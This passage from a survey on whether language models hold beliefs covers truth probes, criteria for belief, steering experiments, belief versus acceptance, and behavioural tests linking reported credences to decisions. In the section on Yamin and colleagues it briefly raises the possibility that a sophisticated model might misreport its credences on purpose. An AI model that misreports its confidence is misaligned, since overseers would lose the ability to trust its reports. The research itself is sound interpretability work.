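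| AUROC when the test reverses the question or the answers | Ordinary probe | With the directions removed | Probe trained on the reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer incorrect? | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Is the answer correct? ("No" means correct) | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Does one statement follow from another? (negated question) | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Is the response safe? (negated question) | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

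For each row, Jang and colleagues found the directions to remove without using that row's reversed versions. The method also worked on other models with up to 32 billion parameters. But it addresses only how a model has to express a judgement, not the other properties that might coincide with truth. A score of 0.8 also leaves many errors, some of which may be the model's own.

The probe's score rose from 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer to 0.812 after the model was asked to judge it. These models may do part of the assessing only when asked, like the models that retrieve what Carla believes only when someone asks. Before then, a probe may be reading a mixture of signals. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) traced such signals to two sources, one that depends on information passing from the question to the answer and another that depends on the answer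 alone. The second could help explain why a probe might classify an answer as correct merely because it sounds right.

### Why training produces a truth direction

A model's first and longest stage of training rewards it for predicting text, much of which is false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that tracking truth helps a model predict text because true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a text that treats the moon landing as a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

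They offer some evidence from a collection of news articles in which annotators marked whether each event definitely happened. About 2.1% of event mentions were marked as definitely false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. The evidence is indirect because a true report can contain a mention marked as false, such as a report that a strike did not take place.

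To see whether such a pattern is enough, they trained very small transformers on sequences of two subjects with one attribute each, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a proportion ρ of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that has seen "France, Rome" can infer that the second attribute will probably be random too. When there are very many possible attributes, this inference saves an average of H(ρ) bits in predicting the second attribute:

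H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

That is one bit if half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even when 99% were true, the models learned to separate true sequences from false ones along a line. They memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training, and the truth direction appeared suddenly after about 7,500.

In the simplest version, the layer adds a vector for "France" to a vector for the attribute. Training sets these vectors so that they largely cancel when the attribute is "Paris" but leave a large remainder when it is "Rome". The model then rescales the total to a standard length. If the remainder is small, the rescaling magnifies everything else in the vector, including the prediction that Japan's attribute is "Tokyo". The model therefore predicts memorised attributes more confidently after a true pair than after a false one. True and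 false pairs become linearly separable only after the rescaling.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in somewhat larger transformers trained on simple English sentences. They also tested one prediction on LLaMA3-8B and found that the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, and a full-sized model may well use others. But the direction needn't depend on style, because it arose even though the artificial sequences contained no encyclopedic prose or slang that could have marked some of them as reliable.

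The explanation does less to rule out the possibility that the probes track what is commonly asserted. In the artificial data, the correct attribute for France is just the one that usually follows "France" in training, so Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth that models encode as agreement with most of the training examples. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept. Distinguishing the two would require false statements that most texts repeat but that the model has enough evidence to reject. Suppose many pages copy the same mistake and place a small Moroccan town in Niger, while a few describe its river, province and mayor, all Moroccan. A direction that tracks common assertion should classify "The town is in Niger" as true, while a direction that tracks what the model takes to be true should classify it as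 false if the model has inferred where the town is.

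## Whether decoded states meet criteria for belief

Even if a probe finds a direction that tracks what a model takes to be true, and not just what people commonly assert, the state it reads may not be a belief. A belief also has to fit with the believer's other beliefs and affect what the believer does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting a state in a language model as belief-like. The criteria are partly a response to their earlier finding that truth probes fail on sentences containing "not".

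Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, what a probe decodes should be mostly true where the model ought to know the answer, the readings should be consistent with one another, the same method of decoding should work on every subject, and the model should rely on the decoded state to produce its output. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any state in a language model meets the criteria well enough. If none does, they don't think it would be helpful to say that models have beliefs.

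### Accuracy

If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, many of them should be true. If what a probe decoded were mostly false, and this did not affect the model's performance, it would be pointless to call it belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein compare the accuracy criterion with the principle of charity, which Davidson and Lewis used in their work on interpretation. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about subjects like monetary policy. Similarly, a test of accuracy should use only statements on which the model ought to have true beliefs, given its training. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on misleading text could have beliefs that are reasonable but false. They chose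 truth because it is easier to check and explains success better.

Researchers can measure the accuracy of all-or-nothing beliefs by counting how many are true. For credences, they need a strictly proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting their real credences. The Brier rule, for example, pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the reported credence. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars from reporting 0.7, but only 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 from reporting 0.9. Researchers can pay people by this rule. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it, but researchers can still use the rule to score a probe's readings. They could also include statements on which no model could reasonably have a firm view, such as "The Milky Way has an even number of stars."

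Accuracy is not enough, because a probe can achieve it by detecting something that merely coincides with truth in the test data.

Demanding too much accuracy could also be a mistake. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that reads the model's beliefs should classify that claim as true. But if the training labels follow the facts, training penalises the probe for this answer, so the probe may learn to use other information in the activations to correct the model. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and hope to extend the method to false ones later. To tell whether the extension had worked, researchers would need evidence of how the model uses the decoded state.

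### Coherence

Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "The bridge is closed" and 0.35 to "The bridge is not closed". The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, but these add up to 1.15. The model's credence that the bridge is closed would be 0.8 judging by the first sentence, but 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 judging by the second.

Someone who held both credences and was willing to bet on them would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge is closed and 35 cents for one worth $1 if it isn't. Together the tickets would cost $1.15 and be certain to pay exactly $1. A researcher could average 0.8 and 0.65 (1 minus 0.35) and report 0.725, but this would only hide the inconsistency.

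The inconsistency may come from the probe rather than the model. A probe fitted mostly to affirmative sentences might give wrong readings for negated ones, even if the model treats a sentence and its negation consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein also don't expect perfect coherence, which people don't achieve either. But if gaps of this size were typical, the readings would be too rough to distinguish a credence of 0.65 from one of 0.8.

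Coherence in their sense also requires the method to work on combinations of sentences. If a probe gives 0.8 to "Paris is in France" and 0.7 to "Proust was a French author", its reading for the two joined by "and" must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change its reading, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same one. Otherwise the probe may be responding to the wording rather than the situation it describes.

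Coherence can't establish that a probe reads what the model takes to be true, as the failures of Contrast-Consistent Search showed. For example, a probe could be perfectly coherent while detecting whether statements are true in an alternative history where Napoleon won at Waterloo.

### Uniformity

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work on every subject. If true statements about cities lay at one end of a direction and true statements about numbers at the other, a researcher would have to know the subject to interpret the probe, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two methods. They require uniformity mainly because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, which takes a method that carries over from questions they can answer.

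Herrmann and Levinstein call the evidence against uniformity weak, and mention that Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. More evidence has appeared since. For example, Poulis and colleagues found that even a simple instruction to judge correctness affects how well a probe generalises.

A better theory could restore uniformity without any change in the models. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more logically complex sentences work better at later layers. This makes sense if a model has to assess A and B separately before it can assess "A and B". A method that predicted the right layer from a sentence's structure could count as uniform, even though it used different layers for different sentences.

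Uniformity is the least convincing of the four criteria as a condition on belief itself. A model might keep track of truth in one way for geography and in another for arithmetic, and rely on both. Herrmann and Levinstein say that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. We would still say that a person had beliefs if their brain stored geography and arithmetic differently. So a lack of uniformity mostly shows that a model's beliefs would be hard to read. Uniformity is also not sufficient for belief, since a model could use the same direction for every subject to represent how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether it is true.

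### Use, and what steering can show

The last criterion is that the model should rely on the state as a believer relies on a belief. Suppose a model is asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state as a belief about umbrellas.

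Grammar is easier to test than belief, because changing a word from plural to singular has an obvious effect on what should come next. The effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, true beliefs help both an honest adviser and a deceptive one, but the two will give different advice.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the probe's direction to an activation while the model runs:

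h_new = h + αw

Here w is the probe's list of weights, and α sets the size and sign of the change to the activation. The small probe from earlier had weights (1.2, −0.8) and a constant of −0.5, and it gave a probability of 0.75 that the activation (2, 1) meant "closed". With α = −1, the activation becomes (0.8, 1.8) and the probability falls to about 0.27. If the model uses this direction to choose a route, it should now be more likely to send people over the bridge.

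With α = −5, the activation becomes (−4, 5) and the probability falls to about 0.0001. The answer may well change, but perhaps not for the reason the researcher expects. Suppose both entries normally lie between 0 and 3, and a later layer has a unit that becomes active only when the second entry exceeds 4. If that unit makes the model more likely to output "bridge", activating it will produce the predicted change, but by a route the model never uses in ordinary operation.

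A successful push therefore shows that the model's answers *can* depend on the direction, not that they usually do. Researchers can make the unusual route less likely by using small pushes and checking that the effect grows steadily with their size. They can also compare the results with those of equally large pushes in random directions, or copy the activation's position along the direction from a run whose input stated that the bridge was open, so that the new value is one the model really produces. Another test is to remove the direction altogether. If the model's ordinary answers don't change, it either doesn't rely on the direction or has the same information elsewhere.

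Even a small change to a model's activations may affect only its choice of words. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false and measured how shifting its activations changed the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". A direction that simply favoured the word "False" could have the same effect. The umbrella example avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to say whether anything is true.

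*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) used a similar test. Models tend not to retract wrong answers, even when they have the knowledge to recognize the errors. Probes for whether a model took an answer to be correct helped predict whether it would retract that answer. The models tended to represent the answers they kept as correct and those they retracted as incorrect, even when this did not match the facts. Steering along the belief direction changed whether they retracted.

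This is better evidence of use than a changed "True" or "False", because a believer who discovered a mistake would take back the answer. The readings also followed the models' errors, as readings of belief should. But the results fit a speaker who treats an answer they have given as settled for the rest of the conversation without believing it, too.

Use, like the other criteria, is not sufficient for belief. A direction that makes a model more polite also affects its output, but politeness is neither true nor false.

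### Applying all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to language models that generate text one token at a time. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each separately selecting information from earlier tokens.

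| Criterion | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for true and false statements | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate in all the models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data | Truth directions consistent across subjects |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

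Some researchers found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. A head's output is a much shorter list of numbers than the residual stream, so a probe has fewer weights with which to pick up irrelevant patterns. But a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads to choose from. Even if none of them had anything to do with truth, and each head's probe were tested on 100 statements, the best probe would still score around 66% by luck. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a head with one set of statements and testing it with another.

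A probe is calibrated if its numbers match how often the statements are true, so that about 80% of the statements to which it gives 0.8 are true. Calibration makes a probe's numbers easier to interpret than those of Contrast-Consistent Search, whose training pushes them towards 0 and 1. But a calibrated probe's numbers need not match the model's confidence. Suppose a model is completely certain of 100 statements, of which 80 are true. A calibrated probe that can't tell the true ones from the false ones will give each of them 0.8, so its readings won't show that the model is overconfident. A set of calibrated readings could therefore be coherent without being the model's credences.

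The result for uniformity resembles Ying and colleagues' result from training a single probe on all their datasets. Both are weak evidence about new kinds of statement, for the same reason.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, and that language models can have propositional attitudes if such an account is right. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Minimal functionalism requires only a few of the causal connections that human beliefs have. The evidence supports this conditional conclusion fairly well. The accuracy of the probes suggests that the states vary with whether a statement is true, and the steering results suggest that the states affect what the model does.

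The conclusion may mean little, though, because simple devices can have the same few connections. A spam filter computes the probability that an email is spam. Its estimates are usually accurate, its probabilities for "spam" and "not spam" add up to 1, the same method works on emails about banks and emails about pills, and the result determines where each email goes. Most people would not say that the filter believes anything. One obvious difference from a language model is that the filter can't combine "This email is spam" with anything else, such as "Anna sent it". Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion covers such combinations, so it is important for distinguishing a language model from a spam filter, but the models did only moderately well on it.

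### Belief and acceptance

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher thinks a bridge is 70% likely to be open. She sends the ambulance another way because the patient could die if the bridge turned out to be closed. In routing the ambulance, she treats it as settled that the bridge is closed, although she doesn't believe that it is. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, following Michael Bratman's 1992 account. When she drives to a friend's house that evening, with no new information, she tries the bridge.

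*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that current probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour, covers many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so the same state could meet the criteria for both. Most of what people accept is also true, so testing for accuracy won't reliably separate them either. Philosophers distinguish the two by how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes.

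Friedman and Duede raise the same difficulty for beliefs that are split by context, which philosophers call fragmented. Someone might read in the evening that a bridge on her route to work is closed and tell a neighbour who asks, but still drive towards it the next morning. On a fragmentation view, she believes that the bridge is closed when she is answering questions but not when she is driving to work. A researcher who studied her in only one of these situations would miss that her belief depends on the situation. A probe tested only on isolated sentences has the same limitation.

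Fragmentation also makes acceptance harder to identify. If beliefs can vary with context, a state that varies with context may still be a belief, so we have to ask what makes it vary. Acceptance should change with how serious an error would be, whereas a fragmented belief should change with the task or the cue, even when an error would be equally serious.

A further objection concerns the two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues found. Friedman and Duede think that a whole direction for truth that went unused, or was used in only a small range of cases, would be very unlike human mental life. This objection seems less serious. The results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that the second direction may be a stage in working out what a sentence says, and people may have such stages too.

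Friedman and Duede propose keeping internal methods but starting from how a system behaves across varied and realistic situations. Probes and interventions would then help explain that behaviour.

### Representationalist folk mentalism

Other critics target a broader view, which they call representationalist folk mentalism. It combines a representational account of belief and desire with the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, or at least robust precursors of them. The critics find this view attractive but premature, because they think researchers have not yet found the right sort of representations in the most advanced models, either by probing or by intervention.

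Even Yetman, who argues from probing and intervention together that language models do have representations, leaves open whether any of them are beliefs.

The evidence still falls well short of showing that decoded states are beliefs. A belief that the bridge is closed has that whole proposition as its content, whereas the probes that decoded "Greg" and "Italy" didn't decode the relation between them. The belief should also be available for inference and planning, and a steering experiment that changes one answer tests very little of this. The evidence would be stronger if a single intervention correctly changed what the model said about the bus, the ferry and the traffic on the other roads, without changing its answers about unrelated things.

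Defenders can point out that nobody has had this kind of evidence about human beliefs either. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that we have much less behavioural evidence from language models than from people, but perfect access to their internals. They think this access makes the step from representations to beliefs easier on a representational theory than on an interpretationist one. But we can have perfect access to the activations without knowing which of them function as beliefs. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the recent evidence on use unclear. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the experiments than about whether "robust precursors" is already a fair description.

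Some more general arguments against beliefs in language models are weaker than they look. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines the arguments that a model's apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down in new situations and that this behaviour has a cause that doesn't involve a mind. Both are effective against the claim that models have minds in the full human sense, but neither rules out every attribution of mental states, and the paper defends a modest view that allows some. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a familiar version of the second argument, that a model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and people still came to track the truth about many things. This reply removes an objection to the view that language models have beliefs, but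 it isn't evidence that they do.

A defender could also argue that acceptance depends on belief. The dispatcher treats the bridge as closed because she believes that a delay could kill the patient, and without some such belief she would have no reason to. So if a model accepts things, it probably has beliefs too. This argument supports the claim that models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that a particular probe has found one.

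### How to separate belief from acceptance

Friedman and Duede say that designing data to separate belief from acceptance would be a research task in itself. One possible experiment would vary the evidence and the stakes independently. The researchers would train a truth probe on ordinary statements that don't mention stakes, and then leave it unchanged. They would then ask a model to recommend a route to a traveller who is either visiting a friend or driving an ambulance. The only evidence that the bridge is open would come from either a passer-by or an official notice. Every version would end with the sentence "The bridge is open" for the model to consider, and the researchers would read the probe there. The numbers below are invented to show the patterns we would expect.

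| Evidence that the bridge is open | Cost if it is closed | Reading if the state is a belief | Reading if it is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by | Low | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| A passer-by | High | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| An official notice | Low | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| An official notice | High | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The recommended route would not separate the two, because a model that was 70% confident in the passer-by's report could sensibly send the friend over the bridge and the ambulance another way, whether or not it also had a state of acceptance. The probe would therefore add information that the behaviour does not provide. Friedman and Duede seem right that a probe tested on isolated sentences can't distinguish the two, but a fixed probe might do so in an experiment like this one.

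Researchers have begun to study how truth probes' readings respond to evidence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much the readings depend on related sentences earlier in the text, and found that the directions the probes identify are sensitive to context. An experiment on acceptance would also have to vary the stakes.

However, a model may treat the stakes as evidence. Bridges in stories tend to be closed when somebody is in a hurry, so a model trained on stories might become less confident that the bridge is open when it reads about an ambulance. The researchers could check for this by reversing which mistake does more harm. In the new version, the other route takes two hours, and the patient will die unless the ambulance uses the bridge. A state of acceptance should now move towards "open", because the driver has to proceed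 as if the bridge were open. If the model has merely learned that emergencies in stories go badly, its reading should still move towards "closed".

How we interpret the results would also depend on what we mean by belief. Some philosophers think that high stakes can make a person lose an outright belief even if their evidence stays the same. On their view, a reading that fell when the stakes rose could still measure belief, though not credence.

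To look for fragmentation, the researchers could hold the evidence and the stakes fixed and change only the task, for example by asking the model to plan a route, answer a quiz question or summarise a report. They could then steer the model along the probe's direction. If the direction carries a belief, steering should change both the recommended route and the model's estimate of how likely the bridge is to be open. If it carries only an acceptance, steering should change the route but leave the estimate roughly the same.

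The same approach could clarify the results on retraction. Researchers could tell a model that leaving a mistake uncorrected would have serious consequences, without giving it new evidence about its answer. If the probe's reading for a wrong answer then fell and the model retracted it, the model had probably been treating the answer as settled for the sake of the conversation. If the reading stayed high and the model still defended the answer, belief would be the better explanation.

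## Whether models act on what they encode or report

If someone says that the ice on a lake is safe but won't step onto it, we start to doubt that they believe it. A model's behavior can likewise make us doubt that it believes what it reports, or what a probe decodes from it. On dispositional and interpretationist accounts, what a system does and would do determines what it believes. On representational accounts, a belief is a stored state, so behavior only tests whether a decoded state functions as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein treat dispositions to act as half of the question of whether ChatGPT has a mind, and don't consider the evidence decisive.

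### Superficialism about belief

Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that what someone believes depends entirely on superficial facts about them, meaning facts that are fairly easy to observe. Interpretationists are superficialists in this sense, and so are behaviourists, who count only actual and potential behaviour. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, and tendencies to draw inferences and form intentions. He leaves out brain states and low-level architecture.

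His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous, which he thinks is just a pattern of tendencies, such as refusing to wear them and recoiling from them. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain explains why they are outgoing, but being an extravert is a matter of acting and reacting like one.

Schwitzgebel supports this with two imagined creatures. One is an alien whose insides are nothing like ours but who reacts in all these ways. The other has insides very like ours but robustly lacks all these tendencies. He thinks most of us would say that the alien finds the dungarees hideous and the other creature doesn't. He adds that we care what our friends believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and infer, not how their minds are built. If he is right, a probe's reading can be evidence of a belief, but no activation can be one by itself.

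Schwitzgebel counts systems without conscious experience as borderline believers at best. For these systems he introduces "belief*", which requires only the behavioural part of the pattern. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, brings it up where relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions from it and sticks to it unless given new evidence.

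In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the fact about Paris, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He expects that people will find it almost unavoidable to describe robots as having beliefs. Suppose somebody moves the pills that a nursing robot left in a drawer. If the robot goes to that drawer, asks whether anyone has moved the pills and doesn't offer the patient an empty hand, people will say that it believed the pills were there, and he thinks they will eventually drop the asterisk.

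His conditions for language models mostly concern what they write, but the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose an interpretationist test that covers everything a system does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports that, on this test, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism in terms of how well the beliefs and desires explain the system's behaviour.

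A test like this can be too generous, since even a thermometer does what we would predict if it believed the room was cold and wanted to say so. *AI Wellbeing* uses the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which fitting an interpretation is enough for belief, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds conditions. Dennett, for example, requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than its physics or design does.

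### What a single choice leaves open

Goldstein and Lederman's test attributes beliefs and desires together because neither predicts an action without the other. Suppose an agent rates the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 2 and that of getting wet at 10. If its credence in rain is c, going without an umbrella has an expected inconvenience of 10c, so the agent should carry one when 10c is greater than 2, that is, when c is greater than 0.2.

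Suppose a model reports a credence of 0.1 and carries the umbrella. Perhaps the report is wrong, and the model's real credence is above 0.2. Perhaps the report is right, but the model minds getting wet more than we assumed. Or perhaps both figures are right, but the model doesn't choose the action they imply, because its output is partly random or because it is playing a character who always carries an umbrella. We can't tell which from the choice alone, as the last two rows of this table show.

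| Credence in rain | Cost of getting wet | Expected cost without umbrella | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Leave it |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Carry it |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3 | Carry it |

More choices can separate a model's credences from its desires. We could offer the model a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. An agent that wants money should pay up to 30 cents for the ticket if its credence in rain is 0.3, and up to 10 cents if its credence is 0.1, however much it dislikes getting wet.

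*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that we can test a reported credence without knowing the model's preferences. One of the paper's tests checks whether the report contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in choosing. Suppose a model reports a 0.1 probability of rain on each of 100 days and carries an umbrella on 50 of them. If the report is complete, rain should be about equally common on the days with and without the umbrella. If it rains on 10 of the umbrella days and on none of the others, the model's choices reflect something about the weather that its reports leave out. The reports would still look perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 10 of the 100 days.

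In their other test, Yamin and colleagues check whether the choices shift in the right direction as the reported credence rises. An agent should be at least as likely to carry the umbrella when it reports 0.6 as when it reports 0.3. They present the two tests as a way of applying Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use.

They applied both to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The models estimated the probability of a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decisions contained information about the patient that the reported probabilities left out. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the others. The decisions clearly shifted in the right direction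 in nine combinations and clearly violated the requirement in one.

So the stronger models' reports were only slightly incomplete. A model could also pass both tests without holding the credence it reports. Yamin and colleagues note that they can't rule out that a sophisticated model might misreport on purpose.

### Do reported probabilities predict decisions?

Smolin and Wilder asked whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about the same case. They did not assume that any single answer gives the model's belief. The cases concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind and nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6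 Terra.

For each case, they asked for 16 answers in separate prompts. Three were judgements of probability and 13 were decisions, such as whether to vote a player out. Twelve of the decisions presented the same four problems in three ways: as a probability above which the model should act, as a comparison of how bad two mistakes are, and as a bet. The umbrella problem is equivalent to one of the four. Going without an umbrella on a wet day is 8 units worse than carrying it, and carrying it on a dry day is 2 units worse than going without, so the first mistake is four times as bad. This is equivalent to carrying the umbrella when the probability of rain is above 0.2, or to a bet that wins 4 points if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't.

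Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief in a case by a number z between 0 and 1, and relate it to each yes-or-no decision like this:

logit(probability of acting) = a + b·logit(z)

Here logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and b must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. The values of a and b vary between decisions. If b is 2 and a is 2.77, the model carries the umbrella about 16% of the time when z is 0.1, 50% when z is 0.2, and 75% when z is 0.3.

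The strongest models fitted this pattern well. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, or the other way round, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference. The predictions also remained accurate for areas and ways of presenting the problem that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

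For the best models, a single reported probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive success of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' reports were less informative, and the degree of belief these models needed before acting often depended on how the problem was presented. For example, it tended to be higher when the problem was a bet. Smolin and Wilder still think these models have degrees of belief, but not necessarily as probabilities that they apply to each decision.

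The strongest models come close to passing Goldstein and Lederman's test in these results, at least for decisions of this sort. But a spam filter with an adjustable threshold could do well on a similar test, because a single score for each email determines what it does at every setting. The language models' performance is more impressive because they apply the same estimate to costs, bets and thresholds described in ordinary words. On supplemented interpretationism, this is a reason to think that attributing beliefs to the models explains something that a description of their design would miss.

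The prompts also directed the models to the relevant question. A model that estimates the chance of kidney disease when a prompt is about kidney disease might not do so during a longer task. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that isolated decisions are a small part of what people use models for.

They also found that the belief may belong to a particular run rather than to the model. They had two models reason about each case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So two runs of one model can reach different credences from the same evidence, and a reading from one run may be wrong for another.

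### Decoded beliefs in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared a model's moves with beliefs decoded from its activations. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a text map of a nine-by-nine grid in which it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They analysed 3,194 moves. They used probes to decode the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, both before and after it wrote out its reasoning. To get a pre-reasoning move, they made the model choose immediately.

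They also needed the model's preferences, which they inferred from its moves by assigning higher values to the positions it tended to move towards. They defined the belief-action gap as the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from the decoded belief. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to the model being directly below the key and 0.2 to it being directly left of the key, and reaching the key is worth 1. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving right 0.2. If the model moves right, the gap is 0.6.

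The decoding results in the table below are for situations held out of the probes' training, and the gap is the average over all moves.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key: decoded correctly (%) | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Door is open: decoded correctly (%) | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Exact position decoded (%) | 34.8 | 13.1 |
| Decoded position within one step (%) | 95.5 | 60.8 |
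| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less accurate. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning doesn't improve the moves just by making the model's beliefs about its location more accurate.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though. The inferred preferences predicted only 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. A large gap before reasoning may therefore mean that the researchers inferred the wrong preferences, not that the model was ignoring its beliefs. They also fitted the preferences separately for the two stages, so a gap of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in both.

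In three cases the model chose to move into a wall, yet when asked, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Because it answered in a separate run, and the question drew its attention to the wall, its answers show that it could work out from the map that the way was blocked, but not that it had done so when it moved. In another 15 situations, its reports about neighbouring walls were all correct, while probes on the original activations were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and the stage.

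When the model changed its mind about where to go, its answers about its situation rarely changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 points in the reasoning where the model's preferred move changed, and asked it six questions about its situation before and after each one. The correctness of any answer changed at only 14 of these points.

The researchers could easily change the model's choice by editing its written reasoning. When they added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. Steering its activations along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering in a random direction. Both interventions targeted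 the choice itself, so they don't show whether the decoded beliefs about the key or the door affected what the model did.

### Changing the belief and watching the choice

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tested this by changing the decoded belief. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights to a user whose tastes it doesn't know, and then learns which flight the user preferred. This happens five times. An ideal reasoner would update its beliefs about the user's tastes by Bayes' rule:

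new probability of a taste ∝ old probability × probability of the user's choice given that taste

The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. If the user is equally likely to care about price or about speed, and their choice is four times as likely if they care about price as if they care about speed, the probability that they care about price rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The belief before the update is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior.

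Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one trained to match the ideal reasoner's recommendations, including those that turned out wrong, and the other trained to name the flight the user preferred. Before either kind of training, the model did little better than chance.

| Test | Trained on ideal recommendations | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the ideal recommendation | 0.84 | 0.69 |
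| Distance of decoded prior from the ideal one | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Distance of decoded posterior from the ideal one | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Follows an inserted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
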